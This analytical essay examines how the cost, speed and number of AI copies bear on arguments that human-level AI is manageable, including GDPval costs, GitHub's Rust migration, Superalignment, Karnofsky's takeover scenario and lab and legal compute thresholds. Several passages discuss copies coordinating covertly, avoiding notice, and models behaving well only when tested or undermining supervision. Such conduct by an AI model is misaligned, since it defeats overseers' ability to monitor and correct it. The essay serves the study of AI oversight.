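GPT-5 cost about $0.76 per task, and expert graders preferred its work to a human expert's on 39% of tasks. The expected cost is therefore $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. The table shows the human cost divided by the cost with AI, so a ratio below 1 means that using AI costs more.

| Model | Share of tasks won | Counting only the AI's cost | One attempt, then redo if needed | Repeated attempts until one is good enough |
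|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The time savings shrank in the same way. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as an expert, but an expert using it finished only 1.12 times as fast with one attempt and 1.39 times as fast with repeated attempts.

These models are now long out of date, but the formula still explains why the price of AI can matter so little. If GPT-5 had been free, the expected cost would have fallen by only 76 cents. GPT-5 cost about 11 times as much to run as GPT-4o, but it saved more money because experts had to redo less of its work. Trying the AI first is worthwhile only if its work is good enough on at least 24% of tasks, which is the cost of the attempt and review divided by the $361 cost of having an expert do the task.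 Even if every attempt succeeded, the cost would still be about $87, so using AI could never cost much less than a quarter of what an expert does unless reviews became cheaper.

In some ways, the method makes AI look less cost-effective than it is. It assumes that every task on which graders preferred the expert's work must be redone, but when graders reviewed a sample of these tasks, they most often judged GPT-5's version acceptable but weaker. It also leaves out the cost of checking human work, which many employers check too.

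Graders called about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if used. That is at most about 2% of all tasks. But if reviewers missed these results and each cost $10,000 to fix, they would add almost $200 to the average cost of a task, far more than the $54 that GPT-5 saved.

The human side of the comparison is changing too. *Joules-to-GDP* (Hartley, Hennessy and colleagues, 2026) studied the same 220 tasks and found that AI has more trouble matching experts who use AI than experts who work without it. It also found that always choosing the most capable model can produce less value from the same amount of energy, so a buyer often has no reason to pay for the best performance.

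### What GitHub's $120,000 bill leaves out

In 2026, GitHub used coding agents to rewrite in Rust the software that runs its Copilot agent. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and that agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of code, for roughly $120,000 in tokens. GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents".

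The $120,000 covers only the tokens. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the project, spent much of those 14.5 weeks on it. If he worked full time at $150 an hour, the rate METR uses for skilled labor, his time adds about $87,000. Teammates also reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new code. GitHub merged 128 pull requests, or sets of proposed changes, while continuing to ship new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

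Even so, Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. If a reviewer could check 400 lines an hour, reading everything would take 2,000 hours and cost $300,000, two and a half times as much as the tokens. GitHub avoided most of that cost by relying partly on automated tests. Any faults that the tests and reviewers missed will add to the cost later.

Rewriting the code with AI was still almost certainly cheaper than rewriting it by hand. At $150 an hour, $120,000 pays for 800 hours of an engineer's work. If Toub and two teammates worked on the project full time, that adds 1,740 hours, for a total of 2,540. To do the rewrite without AI for the same cost, engineers would have had to write and test more than 300 lines an hour throughout the project.

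However, the Bun project probably saved a smaller share of the human cost than METR's tasks would suggest. Sumner estimated that the work would have taken humans 6,000 hours, and the AI bill of $165,000 was about 18% of what those hours would cost at the same rate. The median for successful runs on METR's tasks was around 3%.

Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite this large was not affordable before agents. GitHub would not have hired a human team to do it, so the $120,000 it spent on tokens was an added expense that didn't replace the cost of a team. Total spending on AI can rise in this way even as each task gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the amount OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, but that figure doesn't show whether each task costs more or the researchers are giving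 agents more to do.

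## Whether "human-level means manageable" assumes one human-speed individual

If human-level work becomes cheap, anyone with a human-level model can have it do a great deal of work. This matters for a common argument that such systems will be manageable. The argument is that companies, courts and governments already manage people, including clever and dishonest ones, so they should be able to manage an AI that is about as able as a person.

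Each human worker is a single individual who thinks at human speed and expects a wage. The conclusion that human-level AI is manageable depends on the unstated premise that AI will come in similar numbers, at a similar speed and at a similar price.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the capabilities of AI systems with the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. It argues that control can be inadequate even if AI doesn't surpass people in every field, because more limited systems can be hard to control "when deployed at sufficient scale". By this reasoning, running twice as many copies of the same model makes control harder.

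### What makes one person manageable

Much of what keeps an employee manageable is unrelated to ability. An employee works limited hours and can be in only one place at a time. Training a successor takes years. An employee who wants help with a forbidden plan has to persuade other people, who may report it.

The three imaginary systems differ from an employee in these respects by very different amounts. System A is a single copy that runs at human speed and costs $10 billion a year. System B is a million copies running at human speed, and System C is one copy that thinks 100 times as fast as a person. B and C both cost a dollar per hour of human-equivalent work. The table uses an assumed average of one disastrous act per 100,000 hours of work for each worker, human or AI.

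| | One employee | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work done between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday | 0 | 64 | 64 million | 6,400 |
| Full-time reviewers needed to check everything | about a quarter of one | about 1 | about 1.2 million | about 118 |
| Average time between disasters | 50 years | 11 years | 6 minutes | 6 weeks |
| Cost of running one more copy for a year | – | $10 billion | $8,760 | $876,000 |

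The number of reviewers is based on *GDPval*, in which experts spent about 16 minutes checking each hour's worth of AI work. If an hour of work takes *v* hours to review, *N* copies thinking at *s* times human speed need *v* × *N* × *s* reviewers at any moment. For B, that is 270,000 reviewers at a time, and covering them around the clock would take 1.2 million employees working normal hours.

Employers check only samples of their staff's work and rely on people's wish to keep their jobs and stay out of prison. Sampling would work for B's common faults. A reviewer who looked at one hour of work in every 1,000 would soon notice a mistake that copies make once every 100 hours, but would have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of catching any particular disaster.

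A company could hire enough people to review C's work, but they would be reading about things C had already done. If C instead had to wait for one reviewer's approval after each hour's worth of work, it would work for 36 seconds and then wait for 16 minutes. Its effective speed would drop from 100 times human speed to less than 4 times. Whoever is paying for a fast system will be tempted to let it continue without approval.

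A person is also limited by being in one place. For an AI, this limit depends as much on cost as on the number of copies. In Forethought, Ord points out that someone who steals a model's file still has to pay for inference. A thief would need $10 billion a year to run one copy of A, which only governments and the largest companies could afford, but a few thousand dollars to run one copy of B.

Because copies of B are easy to replace, B can be either harder or easier to control. Stopping one copy achieves little if somebody else can start another. But an operator who controls the file and the chips has more power over B than any employer has over an employee. The operator can stop every copy, go back to an earlier version, read everything a copy has written and run it again on the same input.

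The risk of recruiting allies depends on how alike the copies are. If each person invited into a conspiracy has a 5% chance of reporting it, a plot with 20 recruits stays secret 36% of the time, and one with 100 recruits less than 1% of the time. Those figures assume that people decide independently, but copies of one model, given the same information, would probably decide much the same way. Recruiting a hundred copies might therefore be hardly riskier than recruiting one. If the developer has trained the model to report such plans, though, the first copy approached would probably report them.

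The analogy with an employee therefore fits A fairly well, but managers would need different methods for B and C than the ones they use with people.

### OpenAI's human-level alignment researcher

One well-known plan resembles the argument from analogy but uses the differences that the analogy ignores. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to follow human intent. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said in an interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that this researcher would be asked to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people.

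OpenAI planned to start at the human level so that people could supervise the AI. It wrote that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", which suggests that humans can supervise systems about as smart as themselves. That may be true of one such AI researcher, but it is less clear for the many that could run on vast amounts of compute. The plan therefore relies on the AI doing an enormous amount of research while people have only a human-sized amount of work to check.

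OpenAI's partial answer was a plan to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and to automate the search for problematic behavior. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them. Checking the model this way before it does the research has a big advantage over checking people, because the result applies to every copy.

Cheap copies also lower the cost of such checks. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 hours, testers need about 300,000 hours of work without a failure. At a dollar an hour, that work costs $300,000, and B could finish it in 18 minutes. Reviewing it at the *GDPval* rate would cost almost $4 million more, which a large developer could easily pay.

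The test is of little use, however, if the model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI listed assumptions that could fail in the future, including that models cannot successfully detect and undermine supervision during training.

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different objection, that a human-level alignment researcher would also be "a human-level AI capabilities researcher", able to make AI more powerful as well as safer. The same compute can run a million copies for either kind of research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that it was making strong progress toward having, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

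Later versions of the plan state explicitly that AI labor won't be like human labor. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues for automating the work partly because humans are "slow, and scarce." If an AI safely did alignment research as well as the top human experts, the field could achieve at least as much as it would with human labor alone, and much sooner.

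Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, has also roughly estimated the size of the effort. The *Jan Leike* page of a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten summarizes his idea as putting thousands of researcher-years into the problem within a few months. To do 3,000 researcher-years in three months, the AIs would have to do about 2,700 hours of work per clock hour, which is 27 times C's rate but less than 0.3% of B's.

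People wouldn't have to read all 3,000 years of it, since they could check only the final results. But they would still need a way to judge an alignment method designed for systems they can't supervise themselves. The same summary notes two assumptions behind Leike's optimism. The alignment of current models has to be deep rather than shallow, and AI has to pass through a stage where it is simple enough to align fully but clever enough to do the research. Neither follows from the AI being human-level.

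### Why Narayanan and Kapoor's case is different

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think people can stay in control of advanced AI, but they don't think it is accurate or useful to view AI as a humanlike intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

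Their argument about control is clearest in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. The essay distinguishes capability, or how well a system solves the tasks it gets, from power, or its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power a system has. For example, an AI might know enough to do medical research, but it can't run large experiments on patients unless society allows it. However capable AI becomes, they write, people can choose not to let it operate without oversight.

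In this scheme, the number of copies counts as a form of power, because somebody has to decide to pay for the chips. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore requires people to keep making those decisions, and to pay for oversight when there is a lot of work to oversee, but it doesn't require AI to resemble one individual.

Reviewing all the work could be expensive. At *GDPval* wages, review costs about $13 for each hour of work, while B and C do the work for $1, so a company that reviews everything pays $14 and a competitor that reviews nothing pays $1. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that having people approve every decision would turn into rubber-stamping or lose out to less safe competitors, so they don't propose it. They count on new methods of control, and they expect people to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI.

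They also argue that businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can add to these where necessary. This is convincing where a company pays for its own AI's mistakes, as a maker of self-driving cars usually does, but less so where the harm falls on other people and is hard to trace. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the more basic claim that control is enough even if the AI isn't aligned.

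They also argue that adoption takes time. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganize. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), although they call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of "human and organizational change" will affect the pace of transformation more than progress in AI itself.

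Their example is medicine. AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so it is more useful to ask how to make testing faster and more efficient. A million copies have to wait for a trial just as one researcher does, so this argument doesn't rely on the unstated premise that human-level AI is one individual working at human speed.

Critics reply that AI may help remove the delays. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, describes the view that human-level systems could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. It contrasts this with the view that regulation, liability and infrastructure will delay adoption whatever AI can do. The evidence so far fits either view. People have adopted AI unusually fast, but the review finds no effect on the economy as a whole, which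 could mean that integration is slow or that firms are still reorganizing before the gains appear.

Running more copies could shorten one of the delays. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn how to handle unusual cases "within real organizations doing real tasks", and that this limits the speed of progress. A human employee who meets an unusual case once a year needs ten years to see ten of them. Ten thousand copies in similar jobs would see ten thousand in the first year, and if their employers agreed to share the data, the developer could train the next model on all of them. More copies wouldn't help a company learn any sooner how a decision turns out after five years.

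Slow adoption also offers less protection against criminals, who can use an AI to break into a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital has adopted AI itself. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, treat alignment as one of many defenses, and call society's resilience the most neglected of them. They argue for preparing institutions, so it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence that human-level AI is harmless.

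The disagreement with people who expect much faster change is narrower than it looks. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *AI as Normal Technology* also concedes that AI might improve itself without limit, which could cause sudden effects even if most adoption stays slow, so society needs early warning of such self-improvement.

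### When a test finds that AI is "not yet" able

Another argument for reassurance is that a model tried to do something worrying in a test and failed, so it isn't dangerous yet. Kapoor and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about AI's ability, though not about its danger. They report that AI agents "cannot yet" do open-ended AI research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. They call these first results and plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

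The verdict that a human-level model is manageable can be right about one copy without holding for many. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all ten of its attempts. If its real chance of success is 1%, this happens 90% of the time. Even if the chance is 26%, it happens about 5% of the time. A person with a 1% chance of building a weapon or breaking into a power company would usually fail and might get caught. A thousand copies with the same chance, each trying once, would succeed about ten times if their attempts were independent.

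Here too, it matters whether anyone can pick out the successes. A hacker knows at once when a break-in has worked, and needs only one. Somebody with 1,000 AI-written research papers, ten of them good, would have to pay experts to find the ten. The objection about numbers therefore does little to weaken the verdict on open-ended research, though it would weaken a similar verdict on hacking.

Using more compute on a single attempt can also overturn a judgment that a model is manageable. By Ord's rule of thumb, using 100,000 times the usual inference compute on a few important tasks would improve the model about as much as 3,000 times more training compute. In practice, many methods of using extra inference compute stop helping long before that point, though developers have been raising the limit quickly.

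A verdict is much more informative if it states the number of attempts and the budget. If a model fails all 1,000 attempts at a task, with $10,000 to spend on each, testers can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below about 0.3%. At that budget, each success would cost at least $3.3 million on average. Most criminals couldn't afford that, but a government could. The verdict would also need a date, because the price could fall tenfold within a year or two.

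### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In a 2022 Cold Takes post, Karnofsky makes the best-known argument against "human-level means manageable". He assumes for the sake of argument that AIs will be no more able than people, and argues that they could still defeat humanity by outnumbering it and acquiring more resources. He sets aside whether AIs would want to, and asks what would happen if, "for some weird reason", people consistently built AIs that worked together to overthrow humanity.

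Karnofsky estimates that a developer could run several hundred million copies for a year. He notes that this is over 1,000 times as many workers as Google or Intel had, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, programmer or trader. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and could research ways to run more copies per chip, so their number might soon reach billions.

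Karnofsky compares large numbers of human-level AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if none of the attackers was a genius. The comparison shows why individual ability alone doesn't determine whether such AIs are manageable. But the threat also depends on low running costs, access to hardware, shared goals and coordination.

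#### Cheap running and access to hardware

At A's price, the world's yearly output of roughly $100 trillion would pay for about 10,000 copies. They would be comparable to a large research institute rather than a rival civilization, and they couldn't earn enough to pay for themselves. At B's price, 300 million copies would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, but any copy that earned more than a dollar an hour would cover its own costs.

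Growth would eventually slow. If 300 million AIs offered to write software and analyze markets, the price of that work would fall and each new copy would earn less. Adding copies would also require more chips, which factories need time to make.

Karnofsky had the hardware of around 2036 in mind. The training run he assumes would take about 32 million H100s a full year at top speed. About 20 million H100 equivalents exist now. By his figure for the computing power each copy needs, they could run at most 200 million copies, and only if they did nothing else. By the brain-based figure, they could run 20 million.

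Those chips belong to many different companies and governments, and most are busy with the tasks their owners give them. So the relevant number is how many copies can work toward their own ends without anyone stopping them, and even a small share could matter. If B's copies secretly spent 1% of their time on a project of their own, they would put in as many hours as 44,000 full-time employees.

#### Shared goals and coordination

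Identical training doesn't guarantee that copies of a model share a goal. Copies that all aim for the same state of the world have a reason to help one another, but copies that each aim to finish their own task may compete for the same chips.

Copies that share a goal still need to be organized. Those in the Bun project got in each other's way until a person gave them new rules. More capable copies could presumably write such rules themselves, but if they were trying to avoid notice, they would have to do it without the open messages and shared files that ordinary teams of agents use.

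Karnofsky also considers whether a balance of power among the many companies and governments that will have AI would protect people. He thinks it would not help if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them. He sees the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans as the deciding factor.

That comparison is too simple if only some AIs are hostile. Suppose ten developers each run 30 million copies, and one developer's model turns against people. The other 270 million copies could help find and stop it. The 300 million count as one side only if all ten models share the hostile goal or can make a deal. The forecasting study found that models from different companies make similar mistakes in predicting events, but this is weak evidence about what AIs would want or whom they would join.

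Numbers alone don't decide conflicts. Colonial administrations and small elites have ruled populations many times their size through better weapons and organization. In a conflict with AIs, people would start with control of the weapons, power stations and data centers. Karnofsky acknowledges that people could switch off the servers, though he expects a large population of AIs to find a way around this.

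A milder version of the argument doesn't assume that the copies share goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting goals and achieving them, and argues that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. Millions of obedient copies could negotiate contracts, write software and draft regulations faster than anyone can read them. Even if each copy did what its owner asked, people as a whole might no longer be able to understand or change the result. The copies would have to be cheap and numerous, but they wouldn't have to conspire. People would also lose control more slowly than in a revolt, which would give institutions time to respond if they noticed.

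### Whether expensive first systems would buy time

In Karnofsky's scenario, AI is cheap to run from the day it exists. Ord thinks the first human-level systems might instead cost more than the people they could replace. Under the earlier pattern of development, in which most compute went into training, he would have expected them to cost much less than human labor, and developers could have spent the large profits from deploying them on chips for more copies. But if AI reaches the human level by using far more inference compute on each task, every tenfold increase in that compute can make it up to ten times as expensive to run.

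Ord suggests there could then be a period when human-level AI exists but has little effect on the economy. Safety researchers could study it, and developers could demonstrate it to world leaders, before it transformed society.

But prices fall. If a system first costs *R* times a human wage and its price falls *k*-fold a year, its price will match the wage after log *R* ÷ log *k* years. The table uses Epoch AI's rough range for *k*, which is 5 to 10.

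| Starting price | Time to reach a human wage if prices fall 10-fold a year | Time if prices fall 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the wage | 4 months | 5 months |
| 10 times the wage | 12 months | 17 months |
| 100 times the wage | 24 months | 34 months |

A developer might shorten these periods by training a cheaper model on the expensive one's answers, a method Ord describes. They might also never occur. On METR's tasks, successful runs by recent leading models typically cost around 3% of what a person would have charged. If that holds for harder work, the first AI to do a given job as well as a person will already cost less than the person.

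High prices would also hinder the study Ord hopes for. The 300,000 hours of testing described above would cost over $340 billion on System A. On a system that costs $500 an hour, ten times a $50 wage, they would cost $150 million, which a leading AI company could afford. Ord's argument therefore works best for systems that cost perhaps 10 to 100 times as much as a person. They would be too expensive to replace workers but cheap enough to test thoroughly, and there would be a year or more to do it.

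The delay applies to replacing workers in general, but some buyers don't compare prices with wages. An intelligence agency might pay 100 times an engineer's salary for an AI that could secretly find flaws in a rival's systems. Such uses could begin as soon as the first such AI worked.

### The arguments with number, speed and cost filled in

Once someone states how many copies will run, how fast and at what price, most of these arguments survive only in a narrower form.

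| Argument | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Institutions manage people, so they can manage human-level AI | A few copies run at about human speed, or an hour of work takes very little time to check |
| Human-level AI can safely do alignment research on a huge scale | Tests of the model predict how all its copies behave, and people can judge the final results |
| People can keep AI a tool by limiting its power | People still decide how many copies run and what they may do, and pay for oversight even when it costs more than the work |
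| Society changes slowly, so AI's effects will be gradual | The effects depend on organizations choosing to adopt AI |
| A test shows that AI is not yet dangerous | Nobody will make many more attempts than the testers did, or spend much more on each |
| Human-level AIs could outnumber and defeat people | Copies are cheap, have enough hardware outside human control, and cooperate across developers |
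| Expensive first systems leave time to study them | The price starts well above wages but low enough for extensive tests |

The argument from analogy is weakened the most. Suppose a developer has 1,000 reviewers on duty and wants them to check System B's work as closely as *GDPval*'s experts checked each task. The reviewers would have 3.6 seconds for each hour of System B's work. That may be enough for formal proofs, where a person only has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement, but it is barely enough to read the title of a business plan or a medical study.

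Tests of the model itself could make up for this, because copies are much more alike than people are. That likeness also makes Karnofsky's scenario possible. A million copies of a model that reliably follows human intent may be easier to manage than a million people, but if the model has a serious flaw that the tests missed, every copy has it.

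## Thresholds stated per unit of compute, time or cost

A claim that an AI is human-level is much easier to test if it specifies an amount of compute, time or money. Some researchers, companies and governments have included such an amount in their definitions, but in different units: hours of human work, dollars per hour, shares of a company's chips, or the computation used in training. A system can be well above a threshold stated in one unit and far below one stated in another.

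### Time limits on the human side

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a scale. A system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. A one-second AGI can recognize objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI can pass exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI can supervise large projects. Ngo expects a one-year AGI to beat people at nearly everything, since people can usually break longer projects into parts.

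The time limit applies only to the human. Systems A, B and C give equally good answers, so they get the same *t*, even though A costs over a million times as much per hour of work as the other two. Ngo deliberately left out how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He suggested that a principled measure might be the fraction of the world's compute that a task needs, but expected this to matter little because he thought an AI that can do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share.

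The evidence so far mostly supports him. Successful AI runs on METR's tasks typically cost 3% of what a human would. At that rate, an AI would do an hour of a $120-an-hour engineer's work for $3.60, which buys less than two hours of H100 time at $2 an hour.

System A would be an exception. If chips are its only expense, one copy takes about 570,000 H100s, almost 3% of the world's 20 million, so the world could run only 35 copies. System B's million copies take 500,000 H100s, nearly the same share, but do a million times as much work as one copy of System A. A limit on the share of compute therefore has to specify how much work the AI must do with it.

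Ngo also defined a (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as AI that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year. This definition also needs a time limit for the AI. Without one, a single copy of A could match what 1,000 people do in an eight-hour day by working for 11 months. If the AI also gets only eight hours, B can match the 1,000 people on work that divides easily. C does 800 hours of work in that time, so it loses to them on separate tasks but wins on a long series of steps that each depend on the one before.

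### Shares of a company's or country's compute

The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones, most of which include a limit on compute. The earliest is the "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI that lets a company use 5% of its compute to run "30x as many agents as they have human research engineers", each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed here means how soon the agents finish coding tasks, not how fast they write.

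The AI Futures Project added other milestones in December 2025.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Compute it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Supply 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer | 5% of the company's |
| Automated coder | Do all the company's coding as productively as its human coders would without AI | 5% of the company's |
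| Superhuman AI researcher | Choose and interpret experiments as well as if every researcher matched the company's best, and qualify as an automated coder | 1% of the company's for research, 5% for coding |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, but not all at once | Half of US AI compute for any 10% of those jobs |

The first two milestones require very different levels of efficiency from the AI. Suppose a company has 500,000 H100s and 1,000 engineers, so that 5% of its compute is 25,000 chips. A superhuman coder must do 900,000 human-equivalent hours of work per clock hour on those chips, or 36 hours per chip. An automated coder must do only about 1,000 hours on the same chips, or one hour for every 25 chips.

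The superhuman coder's *f*, the computation needed for one second of thought at human speed, can be at most about 3 × 10¹³ operations, and the automated coder's 2.5 × 10¹⁶. Based on its token counts, GPT-5 seemed to have an *f* between 3 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁴ on hour-long software tasks. An AI in that range would easily be efficient enough to be an automated coder, but might not be efficient enough to be a superhuman coder.

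Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long it would take to get from an AI that does the work at human cost and speed to the stricter milestone, an AI that is 30 times as fast and numerous. Lifland's median was about seven months of progress at the 2024 rate, and Jurkovic's was six. Two professional forecasters gave a combined median of 13.5 months. All of them were very uncertain, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to four years.

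### Human cost or less

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) sets a price threshold of $25 per hour of human-equivalent work. The figure is based on the definition of AGI used by the funder Open Philanthropy in the contest the paper was written for, which was AI that can be trained to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called AI that meets both the capability and price requirements "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from AI that is just as able but slower, more expensive or available only on a small scale.

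This requirement has a large effect on their forecast. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and arrived at a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They gave only a 16% probability to the step that requires running costs to fall below $25 an hour. Without that step, the result would be about 2.5%. Also leaving out the step for building enough chips and power plants, which they put at 46%, would raise it to about 5.4%.

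The 16% now looks too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and thought it 80% likely that AGI would need a rate within four orders of magnitude of that. At the high end of the brain estimate, running one copy would take a million H100s. But GPT-5's *f* on hour-long software tasks was at least 50 times lower than the bottom of their whole range. Harder work may take more computation, but AI can already do a good deal of skilled work with far less than they expected.

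Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument for including price has held up better. They divide existential risks from AI into two kinds. In one, an AI performs an exceptional feat, such as designing a virus that could wipe out humanity. They say the cost is then irrelevant, because the AI needs to succeed only once. In the other, AI harms civilization by doing huge amounts of ordinary work, which requires it to be cheap and widespread.

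Cost still matters somewhat for a single attack, because attackers have limited budgets. If planning the attack took 1,000 hours of work, using System A would cost over a billion dollars.

### What AI companies' policies count

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, sets a threshold for automated research. A model reaches it if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. If a researcher costs $150 an hour, the AI may cost up to $750 to do what the researcher does in an hour.

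The factor of five gives some advance warning. If prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, an AI's cost will drop to five times the human cost about 8 to 12 months before it equals the human cost.

The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic reworded this part in April because readers could have taken it to mean that each researcher produces twice as much.

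In the policy's example, compute grows 3-fold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means squaring that gain, to 81-fold. If compute still grows only 3-fold, algorithms must supply the other 27-fold, which means improving three times as fast as before. With a λ of 0.5, that would take nine times as many researchers, even if experiments did not limit progress.

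Reaching the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to stop. The policy lists measures the company plans to take, such as using AI to check logs of all its critical AI development for security threats. It also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't. The company acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder measures might be sensible.

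Google has recently added lower tiers of this kind. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that in September Google began tracking capability levels below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement as one of several dangerous capabilities. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, one sign that a model has reached the highest level, "Critical", is that new generations of models arrive five times as fast for several months. In the units of Anthropic's example, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast as before, compared with three times for Anthropic's threshold. This comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently.

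The critique argues that OpenAI's threshold comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could happen before it is reached. The three-year figure is right if "several months" means about seven, but if it means three, the figure is 15 months. OpenAI has not specified how many months it means or how much improvement counts as a new generation. The critique also objects that OpenAI had no outside evaluators for this category when it released GPT-5.5.

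As an alternative, it proposes that development should halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months, or about 333 working hours. From a starting point of 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months would bring models to that threshold around the end of 2027. This threshold is easier to check, if METR can build tasks that long, but a time horizon doesn't measure how many copies a company can run or what they cost.

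OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It describes such a model as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The description sets no limit on cost or number of attempts. OpenAI may replace the framework soon, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it.

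OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes rules for all developers, including "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI suggests recognizing the thresholds partly by a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

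Even a numerical perplexity threshold would not measure speed, cost or the number of copies. A model has the same perplexity whether a company runs one copy or a million.

### Training compute in law

Governments have mostly used training compute to set thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra obligations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, uses 10²⁶ operations together with a revenue threshold to determine which companies have to publish safety information. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶, but the US government has since rescinded it.

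The EU and California rules still affect what companies do. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit both sets of rules, and Anthropic wrote in its July policy that it addresses California's SB 53 in separate documents.

Training compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can calculate it before releasing the model, and because large training runs need big data centers that are hard to hide. For years it was also a reasonable guide to ability. Ord argues in Forethought that it stops being one if developers improve models by using more inference compute. By his rule of thumb, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need about 27 times the usual inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁵, and about 720 times to perform like one trained with 10²⁶. The model would still be below both laws' thresholds.

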